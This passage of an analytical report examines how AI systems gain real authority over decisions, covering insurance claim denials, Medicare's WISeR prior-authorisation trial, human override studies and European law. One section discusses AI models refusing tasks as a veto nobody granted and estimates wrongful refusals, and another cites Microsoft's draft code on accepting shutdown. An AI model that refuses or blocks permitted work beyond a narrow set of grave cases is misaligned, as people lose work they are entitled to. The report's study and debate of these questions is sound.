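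These figures cover all denials, whether or not software was involved. Raza, Gerke and Silcox (2026) note in *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence* that reports of AI-assisted blanket denials have increased. They call for more transparency about how the tools approve or deny claims.

The best-known dispute concerns nH Predict, a program from naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth. It compares a patient with about six million others in a database and estimates how many days of care the patient should need. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died. His estate sued in November 2023.

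The complaint alleges that about 90% of the contested denials were reversed on appeal but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. The lawsuit bases its widely quoted "90% error rate" on these reversals, which are weak evidence about the denials that nobody contested. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The other 99,800 could be nearly all right or nearly all wrong.

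Potter reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the program's projection, and that employees who missed it risked discipline. If the target applied to individual stays, a projection of 20 days would have left less than five hours of leeway. UnitedHealth has said that the program serves as a guide and does not make coverage decisions. That may accurately describe formal authority, but an employee who risks discipline for departing from a projection has little real authority over the length of a stay.

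In February 2025 the court dismissed most of the claims in the lawsuit, largely because federal Medicare law displaces them, but let the contract claims continue. Chipman and Graham (2026), in *AI in insurance coverage decisions*, explain that the plaintiffs rely on plan documents stating that clinicians would make coverage decisions. The plaintiffs can therefore argue that UnitedHealth broke its promise by letting software decide, without having to show that each denial was medically wrong.

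No court has yet ruled on whether it did. When the judge issued the *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) in March, the case was still a putative class action, meaning the court had not yet approved it to proceed on behalf of all affected patients. The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) moved back the deadlines for seeking that approval in May. By August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence more than a year after the deadline, according to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026).

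### Laws that reserve denials for people

Federal rules already required a physician or another qualified health professional to review a Medicare Advantage denial on medical grounds before the plan issued it. Several states have since written similar rules for other insurance, with AI in mind. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, to deny care as medically unnecessary. An AI tool may not deny, delay or change care based even partly on medical necessity. It also may not rely solely on data about a group of patients, which would be a serious obstacle for a program that worked only by comparing patients with past cases.

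Texas also forbids automated systems from making such a denial, in whole or in part, while Arizona requires an insurer's medical director to review each one individually. These laws leave insurers largely free to automate approvals, so in effect software can approve but not veto. This makes sense for patients, who seldom object to a quick approval, but insurers bear the cost of mistaken approvals.

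The state laws have a large gap because federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans. A Californian in Lokken's position would probably gain nothing from Senate Bill 1120. Rules about who must sign a denial can also be easy to satisfy. In a separate case against the insurer Cigna, the complaint alleges that a system called PxDx let doctors deny claims in batches under their own names, at about one a second.

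### Medicare's WISeR model

Original Medicare, the government's own insurance, has traditionally required prior authorisation for only a short list of services. On 1 January 2026 it began a six-year trial of a longer list in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The trial, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), covers services that the government considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators. Technology companies use AI to help review the requests.

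A doctor in these states can ask for approval before treating a patient, or treat the patient and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays it. If the company refuses approval in advance (a "non-affirmation") and the doctor goes ahead anyway, the regional contractors that pay Medicare's claims must deny the claim.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, examined this arrangement in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026). The health department argued that WISeR did not change which treatments Medicare covers. GAO answered that WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" from the regional contractors to the technology companies, whose methods and pay could change which claims succeed even if the criteria stay the same. GAO concluded that the department should have sent Congress the notice that created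 WISeR before it took effect.

WISeR also changed the status quo that a veto protects. An earlier GAO report found that Medicare's reviewers examined less than 1% of claims by hand, so a claim was normally paid unless someone intervened. For the listed services, a claim now waits until a company has reviewed it, so inaction favours the government.

The AI has no formal veto under the *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. Before the company reviewing a request can refuse it for failing Medicare's criteria, a clinician must conduct a medical review and confirm that it fails them. The company must explain the refusal in detail. The doctor may resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician who has relevant expertise, or may provide the treatment and appeal the resulting denial.

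Some requests fail without any judgement about the patient. A company can dismiss a request if the identity number is missing or invalid. The regional contractor denies a claim for treatment already provided if the doctor doesn't send the records within 45 days of the company's request. Software could easily make such decisions, which look much like a medical refusal to the person left with the bill.

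The companies also gain some of the agenda setter's influence. They must suggest clinically appropriate alternatives when they refuse a request, and the guide allows them to nudge doctors towards other care as they fill in the form. A doctor who follows such a nudge never submits the original request, so no refusal appears in the statistics.

The companies' pay gives them a reason to refuse. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a company earns a share of the estimated savings from each qualifying refusal and loses the payment if a resubmission or appeal succeeds. It receives only one payment per patient for a given service and bears the cost of reviewing every resubmission. Suppose a wrongful refusal earns the company 100 dollars, one in ten doctors contests it successfully, and each contest costs the company 50 dollars. The company still gains an average of 90 − 5 = 85 dollars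 per wrongful refusal, because it loses the payment only when someone gets the refusal overturned.

With unlimited resubmissions, far more than one in ten doctors may contest a refusal. CMS also audits decisions and can cut a company's pay for inaccurate ones or expel it from the programme. These penalties have to outweigh what the company gains from uncontested mistakes, and outsiders can't tell whether they do without knowing how many mistakes the audits find.

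### What WISeR has done so far

The programme started badly. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes about 1,000 pages of records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained by suing CMS. Cohen finds widespread delays and denials in them, along with reports of patient harm. *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026) reports 5,944 denials and a wait of 83 days. Calculating the denial rate would also require the number of requests, and determining the error rate would require a check of the patients' files.

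Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that CMS later sent letters confronting four of the six companies. In February, 459 cases in New Jersey were waiting for a decision letter, some of them for 23 days, although the company was supposed to answer within three. Arizona's company had sent no decision letters. In Washington, CMS questioned the company's pattern of denials. Hanson points out that the letters don't establish that anyone lost necessary care. But in an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that had once been completed in about two, so a backlog may affect a patient in pain much as a veto would.

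*Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises a study published in October in which Neprash and Barnett estimated WISeR's effect on treatment. Over the first six months, steroid injections for back pain fell by 7% in the WISeR states and rose by 14% elsewhere. The other listed services fell by 22% in the WISeR states and by 4% elsewhere. Services that the government had planned to include but never did showed no significant change, which makes it more likely that WISeR caused the drop. The data also included patients outside Medicare, so the effect on Medicare patients may have been larger.

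These declines capture what a count of denials misses, such as treatments that doctors stopped requesting, but they include both useful and useless treatments. *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*, from the University of Minnesota, acknowledges that the study cannot determine whether patients needed the care they went without. The effect also faded in the second quarter. Doctors may have learned what the reviewers wanted to see, or patients may have received treatments that the rushed start had only delayed.

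Congress can end WISeR but has not. Olsen (2026) reports in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* that the Senate rejected a repeal attempt in July on a party-line vote. The temporary spending law that leaves WISeR running expires on 11 December 2026, and Hanson suggests that opponents may use the next spending law to stop the programme.

### Refusal as a veto nobody granted

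An AI system can also block an action even if its user has not given it the right to do so. Suppose the foundation asks a commercial model to summarise an application for research on dangerous viruses, and the model refuses. The charter gives the model no veto, and nobody has rejected the application, but the application will go no further if the staff no longer read applications themselves.

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing how it wants its Claude models to behave. The constitution allows Claude to act as a *conscientious objector* and decline a task it judges sufficiently unethical, even if the instruction comes from Anthropic. Claude may voice disagreement through legitimate channels, but may not deceive people, sabotage the work or resist being shut down. It should aim to stay out of the task, and not use its refusal as leverage over the wider outcome.

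In Tsebelis's terms, Anthropic wants a veto player that does not try to set the agenda. Claude should also refuse openly instead of quietly doing the work badly, though it need not always give its reasons. Openness matters because a user who knows about a refusal can go elsewhere instead of unknowingly relying on deliberately poor work.

One of the constitution's absolute prohibitions bars Claude from helping any person or group, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. In less extreme cases, Claude is meant to consider whether someone is gaining power through a fair process such as an election or through fraud and coercion, whether courts and other checks still apply, and whether they are acting openly.

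Anthropic argues that people seizing power illegitimately have historically needed the cooperation of many others, including soldiers and officials, any of whom could refuse. If AI systems do that work, a would-be ruler needs fewer people's cooperation, and this safeguard weakens. AI systems that refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power could partly replace it.

Replacing human officials with copies of one AI model can make a refusal less likely. Suppose a plot needs 100 officials, each with an independent 5% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. If 100 copies of a model with the same 5% chance do the work instead, and all respond alike, the chance is only 5%. The human safeguard worked even if most officials were obedient, because they differed from one another. The AI safeguard depends on getting a single disposition right,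 though a model that refused reliably could be a stronger obstacle than 100 human officials.

Claude's refusal is an obstacle only to people who cannot avoid using the model. A veto player's agreement must be necessary, and a government that can run another model without such limits does not need Claude's. Claude also has no immunity, in Hohfeld's sense, against Anthropic, which could train the disposition away. The promise to refuse even Anthropic therefore depends on the company continuing to want it.

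The main objection to refusals is that if a model is widely used and hard to replace, its developer's values bind people who never agreed to them. When one doctor refuses on grounds of conscience, a hospital can ask another, but every copy of a model refuses on the same grounds. Park's "stacked delegation", in which customers can't loosen the limits a vendor has trained into a model, gives the vendor a kind of veto over the work of thousands of institutions.

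People also work under professional codes that their employers did not write, but those codes usually come from legislatures and professional bodies, and members can contest them. A private company can change a model's constitution when it likes. Publishing the document helps customers know what they are buying but does not give them a say in its contents.

The strength of the objection depends on how broad the refusals are. Suppose one request in a million is part of a real attempt to seize power, and the model always refuses it. If the model also wrongly refuses one in 10,000 of the other requests, it makes about 100 wrong refusals for each correct one. That could be acceptable for preventing a dictatorship, since most of the 100 users can rephrase their request or use another tool. The same ratio would be indefensible for refusals meant to prevent bad taste. The argument from abuse of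 power therefore supports a short, published list of grave refusals much better than it supports a general right to decline whatever the developer dislikes.

### Designs for an AI veto

Constitutions and company charters have long dealt with the dangers of vetoes. The US president can veto any bill passed by Congress, but must reject the whole bill and give written objections. Two-thirds of each house can then override the veto. Britain's House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year, and bills on taxation and spending for only a month. After that, the elected House of Commons can pass the bill without the Lords' consent.

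Governments that privatise or rescue a company sometimes keep a *golden share*, which lets them block specified decisions while leaving the rest to ordinary shareholders. The American government received one in 2025 when the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel. Among other things, U.S. Steel needs the president's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or change its name.

| Veto | What it covers | Who can lift it | What happens if the holder is silent |
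|---|---|---|---|
| US president | Any bill, as a whole | Two-thirds of each house | The bill becomes law after ten days if Congress is in session |
| House of Lords | Most bills, for about a year | The Commons, by passing the bill again | Counts as a rejection |
| Golden share | Listed company decisions | Usually only the holder | Usually the decision cannot go ahead |
| WISeR refusal | Listed medical services | The company on resubmission, or Medicare on appeal | The request waits |

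An institution that wants to give an AI system a veto has to settle the same matters. The golden share is a precedent for limiting the veto to listed decisions, and the blocking calculation gives another reason to do so. If the system with the error rates above screened only a category in which 20% of requests were bad, it would block 1,900 bad requests and 240 good ones. The share of blocks that were mistakes would fall from 61% to 11% without any improvement in the system. A foundation might therefore give the system a veto only over applications from organisations registered in the past month.

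The House of Lords shows that a veto can be useful even if it expires. A temporary block gives people time to reconsider, and its expiry limits the harm if they never do. It suits a grant that could just as well be paid next month, but it suits medicine less, because a delayed treatment may be as bad as a refused one. Washington's hospitals were already complaining of waits of a month or more.

Requiring reasons makes a block easier to contest, but an AI system can produce a fluent explanation that has little to do with what determined its answer. It would be better to require a reason that someone can check, such as the rule the request breaks or the document it lacks. Dishonest applicants also learn from detailed reasons how to get through, so an institution screening for fraud may want to give the full reasons only to the person who hears the appeal.

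Who should be able to lift the veto depends on its purpose. If it is meant to catch a manager's slips, the manager should be able to lift it after reading the reason. A manager must not be able to lift alone a veto meant to stop them from abusing power, so the foundation could require six of its nine board members to agree. WISeR is weak on this point because a resubmitted request returns to the company that earned money by refusing it. An independent reviewer hears the case only if the doctor provides the treatment, receives a denial and appeals.

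Institutions also need a rule for when no answer comes, because software breaks down and people miss deadlines. They can let the action proceed, as with the president, or keep it blocked, as with the Lords. The better default depends on whether allowing a bad request would do more harm than delaying a good one. With a blood thinner, either mistake could be fatal, since too much can cause bleeding and too little can let a clot form. An unanswered renewal request should therefore go straight to a doctor.

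## Whether human override works

An institution's charter may give a person the authority to correct an AI system, but the override fails if that person is rushed, lacks the file, knows less than the system, or has reason to fear disagreeing with it. For example, sending a stalled prescription request to a doctor is safe only if the doctor has time to read it.

### Approval, reversal and withdrawal

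A person can overrule an AI system by refusing to approve a decision before it takes effect, reversing it afterwards, or withdrawing the system's authority to make such decisions.

Approval beforehand takes the most time, because someone must look at every case, including the many the system got right. If the foundation's system returns 200 recommendations a day and a proper reading takes ten minutes, the manager needs about 33 hours to review one day's output. The manager also needs the application itself, since a summary written by the system omits whatever the system missed. Explanations and confidence scores are a poor substitute because, as Zheng and colleagues note, they have not reliably improved the joint performance of people and AI. The manager must also be able to judge an application unaided and to hold up an award without being penalized for the delay.

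Reversing decisions takes less time than reviewing every one, because people deal only with the cases that come to light. It requires a record of what the system decided, a way for those affected to complain, and a decision that someone can still undo. The correction must also take effect. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) give the example of a doctor who disputes an AI diagnosis. The system must let the doctor change the diagnosis and then act on the changed version. At Frontiers, Michael Okun's choice of reviewers did not take effect, because the software revoked the invitations he had sent. People who reverse decisions also need protection, because they are telling a colleague or a supplier that something went wrong.

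Withdrawing a system requires different knowledge from overriding a single award. One bad award rarely justifies switching off a system that handles thousands, so the board needs to compare the system's error rate with that of whoever would take over. It also needs someone who can interpret those figures and staff who still know how to do the work. It may have to overrule the executives who bought the system and declared it a success.

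Liu and Xu propose giving people more authority over AI systems as the risk increases. An AI system could handle data entry alone and moderate content under supervision, while people would make the final decision about surgical robots or weapons. This is a reasonable starting point, but it sorts tasks by the harm a mistake would do without addressing whether the person makes fewer mistakes than the machine.

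### The condition for a useful override

Suppose an AI system decides a share *a* of cases correctly. Reviewers correct its errors at a rate *c* and spoil its correct decisions at a rate *s*. After review, the share of correct decisions is

a + c(1 − a) − sa,

so review improves accuracy only if c(1 − a) is greater than sa. At 95% accuracy, people must correct errors at more than 19 times the rate at which they spoil correct decisions. The requirement rises steeply as systems improve:

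| Accuracy of the system | Correction rate needed, as a multiple of the spoiling rate |
|---|---|
| 80% | more than 4 |
| 90% | more than 9 |
| 95% | more than 19 |
| 99% | more than 99 |

An AI system that makes 10,000 decisions at 95% accuracy gets 500 wrong. A reviewer who catches 30% of those errors fixes 150. If the same reviewer wrongly overrides 1% of the 9,500 correct decisions, that adds 95 errors, for a net gain of 55 correct decisions. If the reviewer wrongly overrides 2%, that adds 190 errors, for a net loss of 40. Most employers would probably still consider this reviewer careful, having seen them catch nearly a third of the errors and leave 98% of the correct decisions alone.

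For yes-or-no decisions, the condition is simply that more than half of the overrides must be right. An institution can test this without knowing how accurate its system is by asking independent experts to re-examine a sample of overrides. The test counts all mistakes equally, although some are often worse than others. If a pharmacist's overrides stop one dangerous prescription and delay several harmless ones, they may still do more good than harm.

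Choosing which cases to review can help more than choosing better reviewers. Suppose the system flags 1,000 of the 10,000 cases as uncertain, and these contain 250 of the 500 errors. To improve results in that group, a reviewer's rate of catching errors must be more than 3 times their rate of spoiling correct decisions, compared with 19 times across all cases. The reviewer who made things worse by reading everything (30% of errors caught, 2% of correct decisions spoiled) would now fix 75 errors and create 15, a net gain of 60 from reading a tenth of the cases. The other 250 errors would go unreviewed, so this works only if the system's flags are a good predictor of its errors.

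### Recruiters and judges

Human override often fails to work, according to studies of tools simpler than today's AI models. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) examined 15 firms filling a low-skilled service job similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but recruiters could hire whomever they preferred. The study counted an "exception" whenever a recruiter hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one went unhired. The data covered 445 recruiters and about 91,000 hires made after the firms adopted the test.

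Recruiters who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. Each standard deviation increase in a recruiter's exception rate was associated with 6–7% shorter tenure, in a job where the median worker lasted 99 days. Introducing the test also lengthened tenure less where exceptions were more common, by about 9% at locations one standard deviation above the average exception rate, compared with about 26% at locations with an average rate.

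The recruiters may have had information that the test missed, such as that a particular green applicant was about to move away. To check, Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants whom a recruiter had passed over and then hired in a later month. Greens and yellows passed over in favour of a red applicant stayed about 14% and 12% longer than the red one did. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4% longer, but that estimate is too uncertain to carry much weight. Recruiters also didn't seem to be accepting shorter stays in exchange for faster work, since exceptions brought no sizeable gain in output per hour at the firms that measured it.

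The study acknowledges that its lack of data on job offers is a weakness, because a yellow applicant hired after every green one had declined looks like an exception. The work was also simple and solitary, and the recruiters generally did not supervise the people they hired. A manager who works beside new staff for years gets more chances to learn from a bad choice.

Bail decisions are a harder case because the judge is a trained professional and the defendant's liberty is at stake. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic American city between 2016 and 2020. A points-based program estimated each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations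 to detain, or 18% overall.

A lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one, even if both assess risk equally well. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct would follow if the algorithm released the 80% it rated safest. A defendant in jail cannot miss a court date, so nobody observes what detained people would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released almost everyone in a given risk group, so the researchers could use those judges' cases to estimate how the whole group would have behaved.

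On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than they would have by overriding at random. The 10% who did better than the algorithm show that a person and a program together can outperform the program alone.

Those judges would have been hard to identify in advance. They overrode about as often as their colleagues, and for defendants who looked much the same on paper. The judges' experience and politics were also similar, though the better ones were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, the better judges attached more importance to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges attached more to race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant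 had been arrested for a violent crime while on release.

An institution that wants useful overrides would thus have to record how people's objections turn out. It could let everyone object but let only people whose past objections turned out well overrule the system. Courts could hardly do this, since a defendant is entitled to a judge who can decide the case, but an insurer or a grant-maker could.

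### Experts who see the AI's opinion

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays. The same radiologists sometimes saw only the X-ray and sometimes also saw the AI's estimated probability of each disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. The benchmark was the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists, since no definitive test exists for most of these diseases.

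The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its estimates did not improve the radiologists' diagnoses on average. Seeing the patient's clinical history, which the AI lacked, did improve them. The AI's confident estimates made diagnoses more accurate, while its uncertain estimates made them less accurate.

Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own reading, and they treated the two as independent evidence. Suppose a patient has an even chance of having a disease, and the radiologist's reading and the AI's, each taken alone, raise the odds to three to one. If the readings were independent, the combined odds would be nine to one. But both come from the same X-ray, and if both rest on the same shadow, the correct odds are closer to three to one. Underweighting the AI only loses some of its benefit,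 while double counting can make a diagnosis worse than it would have been without any help.

They conclude that, unless radiologists learn to avoid these errors, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, instead of the usual arrangement in which the AI advises and a person decides. A hospital could therefore improve its results by removing the radiologist's power to override the AI in some cases and withholding the AI's advice in others.

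The image classifier in this experiment dates from 2019. Language models make different errors and produce fluent arguments for them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. These doctors scored about 73% on average, against 85% for the others, although all 44 had taken a course on using AI critically. The trial was small and used GPT-4o, now an old model. A better model would make fewer such errors, but doctors would also get less practice in spotting them.

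People who work with AI agents seem to rely less on approving actions in advance as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) reports that new users of its programming agent, Claude Code, let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They had apparently shifted from checking each step to watching for trouble. This may be a better use of their attention, but the figures don't show how many interruptions were justified or how many errors users missed.

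### Why people go along with a result they doubt

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring program to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. A clerk entered each person's answers to a questionnaire, the software scored them, and the clerk could change the result. Clerks changed fewer than 4% of the results. Even if every change was right, their review raised the program's accuracy by less than four percentage points.

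In an official evaluation cited by GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019), 44% of job-centre staff called the profiling tool useless in their everyday work. Many staff nevertheless treated the computer as the ultimate decision maker, partly because they had to justify changing a profile but had nothing more to do if they accepted it. The formula was also hidden, so clerks who suspected a mistake could not identify the step that had gone wrong. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* argues that presenting the system as scientific justified this secrecy and disguised a change in people's social rights.

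The 4% figure understates the clerks' influence, because some of them steered the result by choosing which answers to enter. This kind of override may help the unemployed person, but it leaves no record, so the ministry learns nothing about the program's faults, and people with a less sympathetic clerk get no such help. A third of the unemployed fell into the profile with the fewest options, according to HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system in 2018, and the government abandoned it the following year.

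Fear of blame can have the same effect as extra paperwork. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright attributes this to a change in the judges' incentives as well as their information, because a judge who could point to the recommendation would face less blame if a released defendant committed a crime.

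Public attention does not seem to make overrides better. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. Any good reasons the judges had for overriding the algorithm before the campaign presumably still held during it, but being seen to make a mistake had become riskier.

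### Giving authority to the less accurate party

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, explain why an institution might give authority to whoever makes more mistakes, contrary to the argument so far. People have little reason to form a judgement if it will rarely affect the outcome. The paper's model extends Aghion and Tirole's to a choice between a human agent and an AI system whose preferences are closer to the institution's.

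In an invented example, an AI system finds a good project in 80% of cases, and an employee who investigates finds one in 70%, independently of the system. The institution gains 1 from the system's choice and 0.9 from the employee's. The employee gains 1 from their own choice, 0.5 from the system's and nothing if no project goes ahead. Investigating lowers the employee's payoff by 0.3.

If the system has authority, the employee's findings matter only in the 20% of cases where the system finds nothing. Investigating then brings the employee 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, which is too little to justify the effort, so the employee stops and the institution gets 0.80. If the employee has authority and can fall back on the system's proposal, investigating brings the employee 0.7 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.42, so the employee investigates and the institution gets 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.87. The institution therefore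 does better when the employee has authority, even though the employee finds fewer projects and chooses slightly worse ones.

The advantage disappears once the system finds a good project in more than 90% of cases. Below that point, an institution may prefer a weaker system. If the system held the authority but found good projects only 55% of the time, the employee would have enough to do to keep investigating. The institution would then get about 0.83, more than the 0.80 it gets from the better system and an idle employee. Athey and colleagues likewise conclude that an institution may invest less in the AI's reliability if it wants human effort.

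The argument assumes that authority motivates people, but the Polish clerks had the final say and seldom used it. Authority encourages effort only if people stand to gain more than they lose by using it.

### The case against oversight rules

Many governments respond to concerns about automated decisions by requiring a human reviewer. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 such policies and argued that most rest on a false assumption, because people are generally unable to provide the oversight required. The policies then do harm by making flawed systems look safe and letting agencies adopt tools they could not otherwise defend. They can also shift blame onto the reviewer.

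Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm suits the decision at all, and to provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then examine this justification before the agency used the algorithm.

One reply is that institutions can remove the causes of these failures. *How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish system, criticises earlier research for focusing on the mental limitations that make people rely too much on machines. It finds that policy, organisation, professional standards and technology also shape what caseworkers can do. If a job centre required a justification for every profile, changing one would no longer take more work than accepting it. But this reply shows only that oversight might improve, and Green could fairly ask for proof that it had.

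Another reply is that reviewers can serve purposes besides correcting errors. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point out in *Humans in the Loop* that a person may also treat someone with dignity, slow a process down or keep it running when the machine fails. A claimant who loses a benefit may reasonably want a hearing from a human even if it makes the decision no more accurate. This justifies some oversight that fails the 19-to-1 test, but not an agency that gives a reviewer two minutes per case and tells the public that the reviewer guarantees accuracy.

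### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. In the first two cases, the person can still demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

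A company could try to get around the word "solely" by having an employee click "confirm" on each result. European data-protection authorities have said that a token gesture does not count, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled out another way around it in *SCHUFA*. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied a low score for someone whom a lender then refused. It argued that it only produced scores and that the lender made the decisions.

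The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to refusal. The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. The lender could not explain how SCHUFA had reached the score, and SCHUFA, which could explain it, would escape Article 22 because the lender took the last step.

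This is close to a legal test of real authority, because it depends on what usually happens after a low score rather than on the lender's formal right. It sets no threshold for how much reliance is too much. A lender that follows the score in 99% of cases seems to be covered, but one that follows it in 70% may not be. Lenders could respond by overriding a few scores just to raise their override count, which would make their decisions worse.

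Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or lending, so that people can understand the systems' limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but that year the EU's legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for systems such as those that screen job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

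The Act requires that people be able to override the system, but an institution can comply without showing that their overrides improve anything. The Act also requires that overseers be made aware of the risk of relying on the system too much. Agarwal's radiologists also made the opposite mistake of relying on AI too little, and a warning against over-reliance might have made that worse. For some biometric identifications, Article 14 requires two people to confirm a match. If each wrongly confirms 20% of false matches, two independent checks would let through 4%, but two people swayed by the same match score could let through nearly 20%.

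### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

An AI system can also influence decisions when no rule mentions it. In April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities, a US agency that supports research, museums and archives, ended more than 1,400 grants. Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body associated with Elon Musk, played a large part in choosing which grants to end. They later described using ChatGPT and keywords related to diversity, equity and inclusion to make the cuts, according to ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026).

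The evidence came out through a lawsuit brought by the American Historical Association and other plaintiffs. The association's *Major Update in our NEH Lawsuit* (2026) announced in March that the plaintiffs had asked for judgment based on depositions and records about DOGE's role. These describe staff giving ChatGPT short summaries of grants and asking whether each grant related to DEI. In May the judge held the grant terminations unlawful and found that DOGE had "blatantly used" race, gender and other protected characteristics to carry them out.

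ChatGPT had no formal right to end a grant. Whether it had real authority depends on how the staff used its answers. If they cancelled nearly every grant it marked as DEI and kept most of the others, its answers determined which individual grants ended. If they had already chosen grants by keyword and used ChatGPT to confirm those choices, it had very little influence. Comparing its answers with the final list of cancelled grants would largely show which happened. In either case, people set the policy by choosing the question ChatGPT was asked. The judge found the criteria themselves unlawful, and they would have been just as unlawful if a clerk had applied them by hand.

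The case also shows that a court ruling can come too late to undo the harm. The ruling came thirteen months after the terminations, and by then a scholar whose project lost its funding in 2025 may have dismissed the research assistants or taken another job. One person reading the summaries before the letters went out could have caught the plain misclassifications in days, but only if that person had been free to say that a grant should continue.

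### Stopping a model in the middle of a task

When AI agents carry out long tasks, people need to be able to override a decision while it is still being carried out. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for its own models. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. It requires a model to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than work around a rule. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027, so the draft is evidence of the company's intentions but not yet of how its models behave.

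In October Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make a mistake or fall under someone else's control. He also argued that an authorised person should always be able to stop the model mid-task.

Stopping an agent takes less competence than other overrides, because the person only has to recognise that something is going wrong, not know the right answer. Someone still has to be paying attention, and an agent that works through the night may have nobody watching. The person must also be free to stop a profitable task on a suspicion that may turn out to be wrong. Stopping can also leave a task half done. If the foundation's manager halts an agent halfway through 200 grant payments, some applicants have their money and others don't, so the manager needs a record of which payments went out and the authority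 to finish the job or undo it.

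## Why authorship standards exclude AI systems

Scientists who publish research by AI agents have to answer for work the agents did, just like the manager who halts an AI agent halfway through its payments. Academic publishing has unusually explicit rules about this. The large publishers let AI systems contribute to a paper but refuse to list them as authors.

### The four criteria

The best-known standard comes from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), a group of editors whose recommendations many medical journals follow. Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author must meet all four of these criteria:

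1. a substantial contribution to the idea or design of the work, or to collecting, analysing or interpreting its data;
2. drafting the work, or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content;
3. final approval of the version to be published;
4. agreement to be accountable for all aspects of the work, which includes making sure that someone investigates and resolves any questions about its accuracy or integrity.

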